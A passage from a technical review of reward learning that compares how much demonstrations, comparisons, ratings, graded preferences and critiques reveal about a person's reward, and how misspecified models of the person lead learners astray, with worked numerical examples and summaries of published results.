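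| Quick arrival | Jam | Short road's average before | Short road's average after | Better road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | −3 (true) | 2.4 | 0 | Equal |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 4 | Short |
| 4 | −12 | 2.4 | −4 | Long |

Before the roadworks, the driver's choices of road can't distinguish the three reward functions, but afterwards each gives different advice.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem can be as bad as possible. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each action whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives each of those actions an average reward of L(s, a) in the new environment. The reward function has to satisfy only two equations for each changed action, one for its old average and one for its new. These equations have a solution because two different probability distributions are always linearly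 independent.

The theorem covers any feedback that the learner could calculate from the expected return of each action, including every kind of demonstration in the study. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and also concludes that such data can't guarantee transfer. Noisy comparisons of finished trips would avoid the problem here, because they reveal the separate rewards of a quick arrival and a jam. But they would not help if the roadworks led to an outcome that had never occurred before, such as a closed bridge.

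The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If it depends only on the current state and action, no redistribution is possible, and Skalse and colleagues note that their strong result no longer applies. But the problem remains in the road example if being stuck in a jam is its own state with its own reward, because the driver's choice of road still reveals only the average.

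Demonstrations in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. If the learner watches the driver both before and after the roadworks, it gets two equations for the rewards of a quick arrival (q) and a jam (j):

0.9q + 0.1j = 2.4
0.5q + 0.5j = 0

The only solution is q = 3 and j = −3. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to choose any transition probabilities for its experiments needs only a logarithmic number of them to learn the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing experts in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

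If the environments differ too little, small errors can make the learned reward badly wrong. Suppose the roadworks raised the chance of a jam only from 10% to 11%. The short road's true average would fall from 2.40 to 2.34, but a learner that measured 2.39 instead would infer that q = 2.5 and j = 1.5, which would mean the driver prefers a jam to the long road. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the condition for identifying the reward holds and both experts are nearly optimal under the learned reward, but that reward leads to poor behaviour in a third environment.

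### Feasible reward regions

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin and colleagues, studies the same limit geometrically. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as steps on a rug and wasted steps, so the learner only has to find the weights w. It also assumes that people choose perfectly. If Φ(x) now stands for the discounted feature totals of trajectory x, a preference for x over y means that

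w · (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) ≥ 0

Each preference rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and the weights that remain after all the preferences form the feasible region. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the region's volume, counting only weights of length 1 or less.

Suppose a robot can take three paths from the same start. The best path has no rug steps and no wasted steps, another has one rug step, and the third has one wasted step. The true weights are −2 for a rug step and −1 for a wasted step. A demonstration of the best path shows that neither weight is positive, which leaves a quarter of the disc of possible weights. If the person also says that the path with the wasted step is better than the one with the rug step, an eighth of the disc remains.

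Larian and colleagues prove in three propositions that, with unlimited feedback, the feasible region for comparisons lies strictly inside the regions for demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops. These other kinds only compare trajectories from the same start. A correction, for example, compares what the robot did with an improved version. Comparisons can cover all of these pairs and many others, so they make every cut that the other kinds make. However, the formulas for corrections and stops also include pairs where the correction or stop makes things worse, and the proofs work only without those pairs.

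The regions aren't always strictly smaller. Suppose rug steps are the only feature, the possible weights run from −1 to 1, and the true weight is −1. A demonstration that avoids the rug rules out only the positive weights, and so does a comparison between three rug steps and five. Both kinds of feedback leave the interval from −1 to 0, however much of either the learner gets.

An assumption in the appendix excludes cases like this. It requires at least one correct comparison that the other kind of feedback doesn't imply and that is violated throughout a region of positive volume. This is almost the same as assuming that the comparison region is strictly smaller, so the propositions mainly show that it is never larger.

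A smaller region also doesn't always improve decisions. In the example with three paths, the same path is best for every weight in the larger region. The extra comparison helps only in another room, where every path either crosses the rug or wastes a step.

### Where the assumptions differ

Skalse and colleagues let each step have any reward, include people who make noisy choices, and ask which reward functions are exactly indistinguishable. Larian and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and they assume people choose perfectly. Fixing the features can remove much of the ambiguity from potential shaping, since a shaped reward may not be a weighted sum of those features.

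The two analyses also disagree about perfect feedback when outcomes are random. In Larian and colleagues' analysis, perfect comparisons are always at least as informative as perfect demonstrations. But an optimal driver's choice of the short road rules out rewards of 3, 0 and −30, which comparisons of finished trips can't do.

The difference arises because Larian and colleagues treat a demonstrated trajectory as better than every alternative from the same start, which is correct if the person controls the outcome. But when a sensible driver takes the short road and gets stuck in traffic, this interpretation implies that the driver prefers a traffic jam to the long road. The propositions are therefore safest for environments without chance, the only kind used in the paper's main experiments.

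### Five answers instead of unlimited answers

The ranking changes when feedback is scarce. Larian and colleagues drew random sets of five answers of each kind in a small grid of squares with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback in the same grid, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

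A single demonstration makes many cuts at once, while a comparison makes only one. Larian and colleagues also tested budgets from 1 to 20 answers. At 15 or more answers, the region for comparisons approached the region for demonstrations, but demonstrations had the smallest average region at every budget. The experiment doesn't show how many comparisons are needed to overtake demonstrations.

### Teaching in more than one environment

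Even unlimited comparisons can't reveal the weight of a feature that never varies in the environment. Larian and colleagues prove a more general result about the differences in feature totals between trajectories. If a second environment has a difference that no linear combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts feedback from the second.

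They construct it by taking the part of the new direction that is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment and adding a multiple of that part to the true weights. This changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses one in the second. For example, if none of the training rooms contains lava, a learner could assign lava any weight.

They also examined 200 random layouts of a grid with two rows and three columns. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of feasible weights, while others left a large region. These regions come from optimal demonstrations alone, so they don't show how much ambiguity unlimited comparisons would leave.

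Larian and colleagues developed a method called hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT) for choosing which environments to teach in. It lists every cut that the available feedback could make across the training environments, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new cuts until all are covered. It chooses the individual pieces of feedback in the same way. The teacher must already know the true reward, so HSCOT is not a method for discovering an unknown one.

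The experiments tested HSCOT on 50 grid layouts and 50 lava mazes, keeping 10 of each for evaluation and repeating everything with 10 random seeds. They measured held-out regret, the average reward lost in layouts the learner hadn't seen. HSCOT had zero held-out regret in the grids with every kind of feedback, and close to zero in the lava mazes. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random across environments led to higher regret in both.

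The choice of environments therefore mattered more in these tests than the theoretical ranking of feedback types. Comparisons have the smallest feasible region with unlimited feedback, but well-chosen demonstrations and corrections did as well on unseen grids. The feedback types differed mainly in how many environments the method needed. Averaged across the two domains, it needed 4.9 for demonstrations, 6.9 for both comparisons and corrections, and 8.9 for stops.

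When feedback was chosen at random, stops even outperformed comparisons in the lava mazes. People stop a robot mostly when it is about to enter lava, the most important feature of the reward, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava.

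## How much each answer reveals when data are limited

In Larian and colleagues' grid, comparisons left the least ambiguity with unlimited feedback, but demonstrations left the least when the learner had only five answers. Identifiability covers only what remains unknown after unlimited feedback, so it can't explain this reversal. Fisher information measures how much each further answer sharpens the learner's estimate.

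Suppose the reward depends on one unknown number w. The Fisher information I of an answer is the average squared rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as w changes. With a large number n of independent answers, the best estimate of w has a variance of about 1/(nI), so if each answer has three times the information, the learner needs a third as many for the same accuracy. I depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, and ranking kinds of feedback by Fisher information can give different results for different users.

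### One formula for every choice

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x) = w · φ(x), and the person follows the exponential choice formula. The derivative of log P(x | w) is then β(φ(x) − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of the features under the choice probabilities. Averaging its square gives

I(w) = β² · Cov(φ)

Cov(φ) is the covariance of the features across the choice set, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each option. An answer is informative when the options differ widely and the person could plausibly choose any of them. If the person is almost certain to choose one option, the covariance is close to zero.

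For a comparison in which the person picks x with probability p, the formula becomes

I(w) = β² · p(1 − p) · (φ(x) − φ(y))(φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ

This matrix contains information about only one direction. If two letters differ in firmness and length, comparing them reduces the learner's uncertainty about one combination of the two weights, but not about any combination at right angles to it. A demonstration reduces uncertainty in every direction in which the alternatives vary.

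Having more directions doesn't always make the demonstration more informative. Suppose firmness is the only feature, the possible letters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the person chooses almost at random. The variance of firmness is then 1/12, so a demonstration gives β²/12 of information. A comparison of the mildest letter with the firmest gives β²/4, three times as much. With β = 1, the learner can estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.2 from 100 such comparisons, but would need 300 demonstrations to match that.

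The comparison is more informative here because the learner chose a good pair. Two letters picked at random are usually closer together, and comparing them gives only β²/24 on average, half as much as a demonstration. When the choice set is large and the person chooses almost at random, a demonstration is worth about two comparisons of random pairs, whatever the features and however many alternatives there are. In the earlier example of a perfect chooser with a thousand possible letters, a demonstration was worth 999 comparisons.

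With two features, the learner can still get the threefold advantage by choosing pairs that complement each other. It asks the person to compare a firm, long letter with a mild, short one, and then a firm, short letter with a mild, long one. The two comparisons give β²/2 of information about each weight, while two demonstrations give β²/6. This works only if the learner has letters at these extremes and the person still finds the choices difficult.

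As choices become more predictable, the advantage shifts to demonstrations. The next table uses the single feature again and gives the information in multiples of β². In the last column, the learner can pick the most informative pair instead of the two extremes.

| β × weight | Chance of picking the better extreme | Demonstration | Comparison of extremes | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
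| 2 | 88% | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

The two kinds of feedback are equally informative when β times the weight is about 2.7, where the person would pick the better extreme 94% of the time. Above that value, comparing the extremes is a poor question because the answer is obvious. The most informative pair is one on which the person is right about 92% of the time, but the learner can find such a pair only if it already has a rough estimate of the weight.

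All these figures assume the same β for both kinds of feedback. If β is twice as large for comparisons as for demonstrations, a close comparison provides four times as much information as it would if the two were equal, and the threefold advantage becomes twelvefold.

The formula also covers rankings, because the Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices whose information adds up. For four drafts of nearly equal reward, the top pick gives as much information as 1.5 comparisons of random pairs. The full ranking gives as much as 3.8, fewer than the six pairwise preferences it implies, because those preferences overlap. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early chat model, split rankings into pairs and treated the pairs as separate comparisons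 when fitting the reward. They prove that this method converges to the right reward but wastes some of the data. In their simulations, it wasted more with rankings of nine items than with rankings of four.

### Ratings against comparisons

Suppose a rating equals the true reward plus noise with variance σ². The difference between two ratings then has noise variance 2σ², so the pair provides 1/(2σ²) of information about the difference in reward. A comparison provides β²p(1 − p) of information about the same difference.

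With β = 1 and two results of almost equal reward, the comparison gives 0.25 units of information, and two ratings give the same amount when σ² = 2. If the gap in reward is large enough that p = 0.95, the comparison gives only 0.0475, and two ratings give more as long as σ² is below about 10.5. The comparison gives less here because an easy choice reveals little about the size of the gap, while the precision of two ratings doesn't depend on that size.

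This calculation compares two ratings with one comparison. If every answer costs the same, two ratings should be measured against two comparisons, and for a close pair the ratings are more informative only when σ² is below 1. But the learner can reuse a rating in every pair that includes the rated result. Suppose it has ten results of nearly equal reward and spreads its answers evenly, either over the ten results or over the 45 pairs. Ratings are then more informative when σ² is below 1.8, and this limit approaches 2 as the number of results grows. Reuse raises the limit by no more than a factor of two because the learner can also combine comparisons. Comparing A with B and B with C provides evidence about A against C.

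A bigger problem for ratings is that people use scales differently. If one rater grades everything a point higher than another, this offset cancels out when the same rater grades both results, but not when two raters grade one each. If τ² is the variance of these offsets, two ratings from different people provide information of only 1/(2σ² + 2τ²). With σ² = 1.5 and no offsets, this is 0.33, more than a close comparison provides. With τ² = 1, it is 0.20, which is less. A comparison avoids the problem because one person judges both results. The learner could also estimate each rater's offset, but that takes many ratings per person and assumes that the offset stays the same over time.

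### Measuring the noise in people's answers

A rating from 0 to 100 can convey more information than a comparison, which gives at most one bit. But when people compare two items directly, they make a separate judgment. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) examines whether that judgment is less noisy than a comparison computed from two scores.

In Thurstone's model, a person senses the difference between two items with normally distributed noise and reports only which is better. For a close pair, this report keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the Fisher information in the sensed difference. Comparisons are therefore more informative than ratings for close pairs if the noise variance of a side-by-side judgment is less than 64% of the noise variance of the difference between two ratings.

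Shah and colleagues tested the noise levels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks they recruited 100 workers and assigned each at random to give either numbers or comparisons. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give revised figures:

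| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons computed from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
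| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than scores in six of the seven tasks, though the difference was often small. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their error figures measure how often workers disagreed with one another. These two tasks are the closest to reward learning, and comparisons produced less disagreement in one but more in the other. Comparing may have taken less time partly because workers gave fewer answers, one per pair instead of one per item.

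Lower noise per answer doesn't guarantee a better final estimate, so Shah and colleagues also used answers from five workers at a time to estimate the underlying quantities in three tasks. With comparisons, the squared error was about half as large for distances (0.17 versus 0.33), somewhat smaller for piano notes (0.44 versus 0.51), and almost the same for spelling mistakes (0.36 versus 0.35). Comparisons produced a more accurate order in all three tasks.

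Their theorem shows why neither kind of answer is always better. With d items and n answers, the average squared error per item is σ²d/n for ratings and proportional to d/n for comparisons. Which kind is better therefore depends only on the noise levels and the range of the true values, and collecting more answers doesn't change it. The theorem doesn't give the break-even point, however, because its upper and lower bounds are too far apart. In the 2014 version, they differ by a factor of more than 500 million when the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true values run from −1 to 1.

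Shah and colleagues recommend first measuring the noise in both kinds of answer on a few items with known values. In most reward learning, such items exist only if researchers assign people a known goal.

### Preferences with a strength

Companies often collect graded preferences, such as "slightly better", and then discard the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 recorded four levels of preference, then merged the top two and dropped the answers in the other two.

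Liu and colleagues instead turn each label into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". They fit the reward by minimising

−Z · log P(x preferred to y) − (1 − Z) · log P(y preferred to x)

where P follows the Bradley–Terry model. With only the labels 0 and 1, this is the usual training objective. Their one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers x.

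Under this assumption, the learner can turn a finer label into a yes/no label by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability Z, so the finer label ranks higher in Blackwell's order. Liu and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee of how well the model will perform on new data.

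Extra levels could make each label many times more informative. Suppose 80% of people prefer x. A yes/no label then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With three levels, the label could be 1 for 60% of annotators and 0.5 for the rest, which still averages 0.8 but has a variance of only 0.06. With five levels, it could be 0.75 for 80% and 1 for the rest, with a variance of 0.01. One of these five-level labels is as informative as 16 yes/no labels for estimating the 80% figure. But the assumption also holds if annotators use only the two extreme labels, in which case the extra levels add nothing.

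The larger gain requires individual annotators to know roughly what share of the population agrees with them. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, but this asks them to estimate other people's preferences as well as report their own. Random errors in these estimates cancel out across annotators, but shared habits still bias the result. If everyone avoids strong labels and chooses "slightly better" for a response that 95% of people prefer, the learner infers a reward gap of 1.1 instead of 2.9.

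Liu and colleagues compared yes/no, three-level and five-level labels with the exact probabilities in reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Finer labels led to higher accuracy on data like the training set and on other data. Including some ties also helped when the number of examples was held fixed. A separate model generated all the labels, so the experiments don't show whether human annotators satisfy the assumption. Chen et al., in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, added quality-level annotations to preferences and reported accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than that of earlier reward models, but also changed the model itself.

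### Coverage

A learner can have plenty of information in total and still choose badly if too little of it concerns some of the options. Suppose the learner has thousands of comparisons between letters A and B, but only one between B and C. If C's reward is 1 lower than B's and β is 1, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward that the fitting procedure allows, so the learner sends C. More comparisons between A and B don't reduce this risk.

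Zhu and colleagues give a problem with four actions in which a learner that trusts the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size above one. They propose a pessimistic learner, which judges each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. When the compared pairs cover every feature direction, its loss is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, δ the probability that the bound fails, and C a constant. The number γ has the form p(1 − p) for a pair with a large reward gap, so the bound is weak when some choices are nearly certain.

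The last factor measures coverage. Σ is the average of (φ(x) − φ(y))(φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ over the compared pairs, φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy, and v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The factor is large when the best policy differs from the reference in ways the comparisons rarely tested. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the pessimistic learner by more than a constant factor. They see the usual RLHF penalty for moving far from the original model as a form of pessimism.

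Coverage also depends on how the compared pairs connect. Suppose ten drafts have nearly equal rewards and the total number of comparisons is fixed. If the learner compares only neighbours in a chain, errors add up along the nine links, and the estimated gap between the two end drafts has nine times the variance it would have if the comparisons covered all pairs evenly. If the learner instead compares every draft with one central draft, the estimated gap between any two of the other drafts has twice the variance it would have under even coverage. In crowdsourcing experiments by Shah and colleagues, covering all pairs gave the smallest errors, and a chain gave the largest.

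A system that can try new behaviour can fill gaps in coverage itself. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from comparisons with no more trials in the environment than with direct rewards. The algorithm gets its rewards from an interface, which keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, the interface checks whether these functions give it roughly the same value. If they don't, a person compares the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times, and the interface converts the trajectory's share of wins into a reward.

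The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of trials. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most proportional to D²/(α²g²), where g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. D is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each reward remains uncertain even to someone who roughly knows the earlier ones. α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to choice probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the slope at any point on this curve is p(1 − p).

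If two trajectories can differ in reward by 10, then 1/α² is about 500 million, so the guarantee may be useless for long tasks. The guarantee also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair again will probably remember their first answer.

Demonstrations have good coverage in one respect, because they come from situations that a skilled person actually reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a form of imitation that chooses, from a set Π of candidate policies, the one under which the demonstrated actions are most probable. If Π includes the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

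H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates, n is the number of demonstrations, and H is the Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the learned policy and the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, H² is at least as large as the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert's at any point in a run. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that chance is at most 3.4%. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, although longer tasks may need a larger Π.

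Ten times as many demonstrations reduce this bound to a tenth, while ten times as many comparisons reduce Zhu and colleagues' bound only to about a third. But the imitation bound covers how closely the learner matches the expert, so the learner may copy a mediocre expert's mistakes. The comparison bound covers the loss relative to the best policy, which may be better than anything the person could demonstrate.

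### How critiques can replace trial and error

Xu and colleagues' hypothesis verifier doesn't assign probabilities to remarks, so Fisher information can't measure how quickly critiques narrow down the reward. They adapt the eluder dimension instead.

Their version, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action is new. An action counts as new if two descriptions can both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions and still imply different rewards for it. The dimension is small when a few pieces of feedback are enough to predict the rewards of all the other actions.

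Their main example is a solution with L steps, where each step has S options and only one combination is correct. The same structure fits a letter with six sentences and ten possible versions of each. The dimension grows as follows:

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole letter is right | S^L | 1,000,000 |
| Which sentence is the first wrong one | S × L | 60 |
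| The correct version of the first wrong sentence | L | 6 |
| The whole correct letter | Constant | 1 |

If the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", it may have to try every combination of sentences. If it is told which sentence is the first wrong one, it can revise that sentence until the reported mistake moves further down, then continue from there. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the length of the letter instead of exponentially. Each row also ranks above the one before it in Blackwell's order.

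The exponential advantage of critiques is over a pass/fail reward, not over ratings in general. If a rating showed how many sentences were correct, the learner could change one sentence at a time and see whether the number rose. The learner would then need at most 55 attempts, about as many as with a critique that points to the first mistake.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that learning from language is no harder than learning from reward, meaning that the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one. This holds if the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any two descriptions that imply different rewards.

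Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every description that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on the description that promises the highest reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors in T, its total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim

where N is roughly the number of descriptions that the verifier can distinguish and dim is the transfer eluder dimension. In the letter example, √dim falls from 1,000 with pass/fail feedback to about 8 when the learner hears where the first mistake is. The dependence on T is slow, since halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. With a verifier that measures squared error, it takes only four times as many.

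Learning can be easy even when the dimension is high. If someone names the best action but gives no information about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX stops exploring after one step. The bound is therefore a guarantee for favourable cases, and Xu and colleagues leave open how to measure the true difficulty of learning.

The guarantee also depends on reading the critique correctly. The set of descriptions must include the true one, and the learner must have access to the reward each description implies. On average, the verifier must rate the true description as at least as consistent with the feedback as any other. Occasional misreadings are acceptable if they don't favour a wrong description. But suppose a tenant says "too apologetic" about tone, and the verifier always treats it as a complaint about length. Each such remark then counts against the true description,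 which HELiX may eventually discard. More critiques would only strengthen the learner's conclusion that the tenant wants a shorter letter.

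## When the learner misunderstands the person

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that more informative feedback is never worse, but only for a learner that knows how probable each answer is under each reward function and updates its beliefs correctly. Real learners rely on an assumed model of the person. A mismatch between that model and how the person answers is called misspecification.

In the example of the two letters, the cautious payoffs are 1 for sending the right letter, −10 for sending the wrong one and 0 for sending nothing. Suppose comparisons are 80% accurate, but the learner treats them as 99% accurate. After one comparison, it assigns a 99% probability to the favoured letter and calculates an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 from sending it. The actual average is −1.2, so the learner would do better to ignore the user and send nothing. At 90% accuracy, the average is still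 −0.1. This learner benefits from comparisons only if they are more than 91% accurate.

In Bradley–Terry terms, the learner overestimates β by a factor of 3.3, because ln 99 is 3.3 times ln 4. The opposite mistake does less damage here. A learner that mistakes a 95%-accurate comparison for an 80%-accurate one sends nothing and misses an average payoff of 0.45, but never loses anything. Ghosal and colleagues likewise advise underestimating β when in doubt.

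### When better data lead to worse decisions

Suppose the learner overestimates β by the same factor for every comparison. After a 60%-accurate comparison, the learner is 79% sure, sends nothing and gets 0. After a 70%-accurate comparison, it is 94% sure, sends the letter and gets 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 on average. The 70% comparison ranks higher in Blackwell's order, yet this learner is much worse off with it.

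In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) work out exactly when this can happen. They study data that someone else will act on, as when a company runs a trial for a regulator, and note that a misspecified learner is a special case. Their "usage risk" is the expected loss from applying a fixed decision rule to the data. It equals the loss from the best possible use of the data plus an "incompatibility cost", the extra loss from using the rule instead. With the over-trusted 80% comparison, the best use is to send nothing, so the whole loss of 1.2 is incompatibility cost.

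The condition concerns the rule's posterior risk, which is the expected loss of the action the rule takes, as a function of the correct posterior. For the two learners it looks like this, where a loss is a negative payoff:

| Correct belief in A | Loss of a correct learner | Loss of the over-trusting learner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 |
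| 100% | −1 | −1 |

The figures below 50% mirror those above it. The correct learner's curve is flat in the middle and slopes down at both ends. It is concave, meaning a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. The over-trusting learner's curve is also flat in the middle, but it jumps to about 2.7 at a belief of 67% and then falls in a straight line to −1. This curve is not concave, because a line between its points at 30% and 70% passes through 2.3 at 50%, where the curve is at 0.

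That line gives the expected loss after the 70% comparison, which moves the correct belief from 50% to either 30% or 70%. More informative data always spread beliefs out this way, so the expected loss moves from a point on the curve to a point on such a line. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data never increase the usage risk if and only if the posterior risk is concave. Their result applies when there are finitely many states and the rule's action depends only on the correct posterior.

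Expected information gain can choose the wrong feedback for a learner that misunderstands the person, because it never favours the less informative of two ranked experiments, even when that one would serve the learner better. Every other measure of average uncertainty has the same problem. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a manufacturer inspects goods to convince a sceptical buyer. Planning inspections around the buyer's rule led to an average loss of 0.27. When the manufacturer stopped as soon as its own decision was settled, the loss was 0.65, worse than the 0.52 from spending the whole budget on random inspections.

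### Which updating rules always benefit from information

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks which ways of updating avoid this problem in every decision. The main results cover rules that distort each correct posterior in a fixed way, whatever experiment produced it. A rule is Blackwell monotone if a more informative experiment never lowers the expected payoff, calculated with the correct probabilities. It is strictly monotone if every real increase in information also raises that payoff in at least one decision. Whitmeyer proves that Bayes' rule is the only strictly monotone rule of this type.

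A learner that overreacts moves its beliefs too far from the prior, and its losses compared with having no information can be arbitrarily large. A learner that underreacts never does worse than with no information, but it can do worse with more information than with less. In Whitmeyer's example, an action has a payoff of 20 in one state and −30 in the other, so it is worth taking only if the first state is more than 60% likely. The prior is 50%, and the learner moves its belief only half as far as it should.

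After one experiment, the correct belief is 75% two-thirds of the time and 0% otherwise. When the correct belief is 75%, the learner's belief rises only to 62.5%, but that is enough for it to act, and its average payoff is 5. A more informative experiment splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5%, with equal chances. The learner's belief rises to 56% in the first case and 69% in the second. It acts only at 69%, and its average payoff falls to 4.6. A Bayesian learner gets 5 from either experiment.

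Without the strictness requirement, one other rule works when there are two reward functions. The learner follows Bayes' rule but keeps its belief between fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%. More information never hurts this learner, but with the cautious payoffs it never sends a letter, because it would need to be 91% sure. With three or more reward functions, the only continuous Blackwell monotone rules are Bayes' rule and ignoring the evidence.

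### More answers do not correct a wrong model

A large dataset does not necessarily help a misspecified learner, meaning one whose candidate explanations are all false. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) builds on a 1966 result by Berk, who showed that a Bayesian learner in this situation converges on whichever explanation is closest to the truth.

Suppose two flatmates share an account. One wants letter A and gives two-thirds of the answers, the other wants B and gives the rest, and both are 80% accurate. Overall, 60% of the answers favour A. Under the learner's assumption that there is only one user, the share should be 80% if that user wants A and 20% if they want B. Since 60% is closer to 80%, the learner eventually becomes almost certain that the user wants A. If two-thirds of the letters are for the first flatmate, sending A every time has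 an average payoff of 2/3 − 10/3 = −2.7.

Bervoets and colleagues study a more conservative rule:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

Here γ shrinks as answers accumulate, for example as 1/n after n answers. They prove that the learner's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its candidate explanations. With the flatmates, the learner's belief in A settles at two-thirds. It then correctly predicts that 60% of answers will favour A, and it sends nothing. Lowering β would only delay the Bayesian learner's mistake, because the evidence for A would keep adding up.

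The conservative rule works well here because the truth is a mixture. If the answers came from one careless user who wanted A but picked it only 60% of the time, the rule would leave the learner permanently unsure, while the Bayesian learner would correctly conclude that the user wanted A.

### Small errors in a model of behaviour

Researchers have proved both discouraging and encouraging results about how a wrong model of the person affects the reward inferred from demonstrations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that has unlimited demonstrations and finds a reward function that explains them under its assumed model. They call the model robust to an error if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one in a chosen sense, such as having the same optimal policies.

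A model that assumes the person behaves perfectly is not robust to any error. With the exponential (Boltzmann) choice model, the learner still finds the optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, this model is robust only to a wrong β. With unlimited demonstrations, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. It mattered in the over-trust example because the learner had only one answer.

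None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this holds however small the error is. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. Even a tiny error in either parameter rules out any guarantee below 0.5, which they described as a very large distance.

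The cause is that demonstrations leave the rewards ambiguous. In the road example, the driver's choices show that the short road's average reward is 2.4 higher than the long road's. Suppose the learner thinks the chance of a jam is 11% instead of 10%. Rewards of 3 for a quick arrival and −2.5 for a jam fit the choices, but so do −100 for a quick arrival and 831 for a jam. With the real 10% chance, the first pair gives the short road an average of about 2.45, which is nearly right. The second gives −6.9, so the learner recommends the long road. If the learner had known the real chance, the ambiguity would have been harmless, because every pair that fitted the choices would have given exactly 2.4.

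A wrong discount rate causes the same problem, because the terms that potential shaping adds to a reward cancel at only one rate. If the learner's rate is 0.01 too high and its inferred reward includes a potential of 1,000 for some state, the part that doesn't cancel acts like a bonus of 10 for entering that state.

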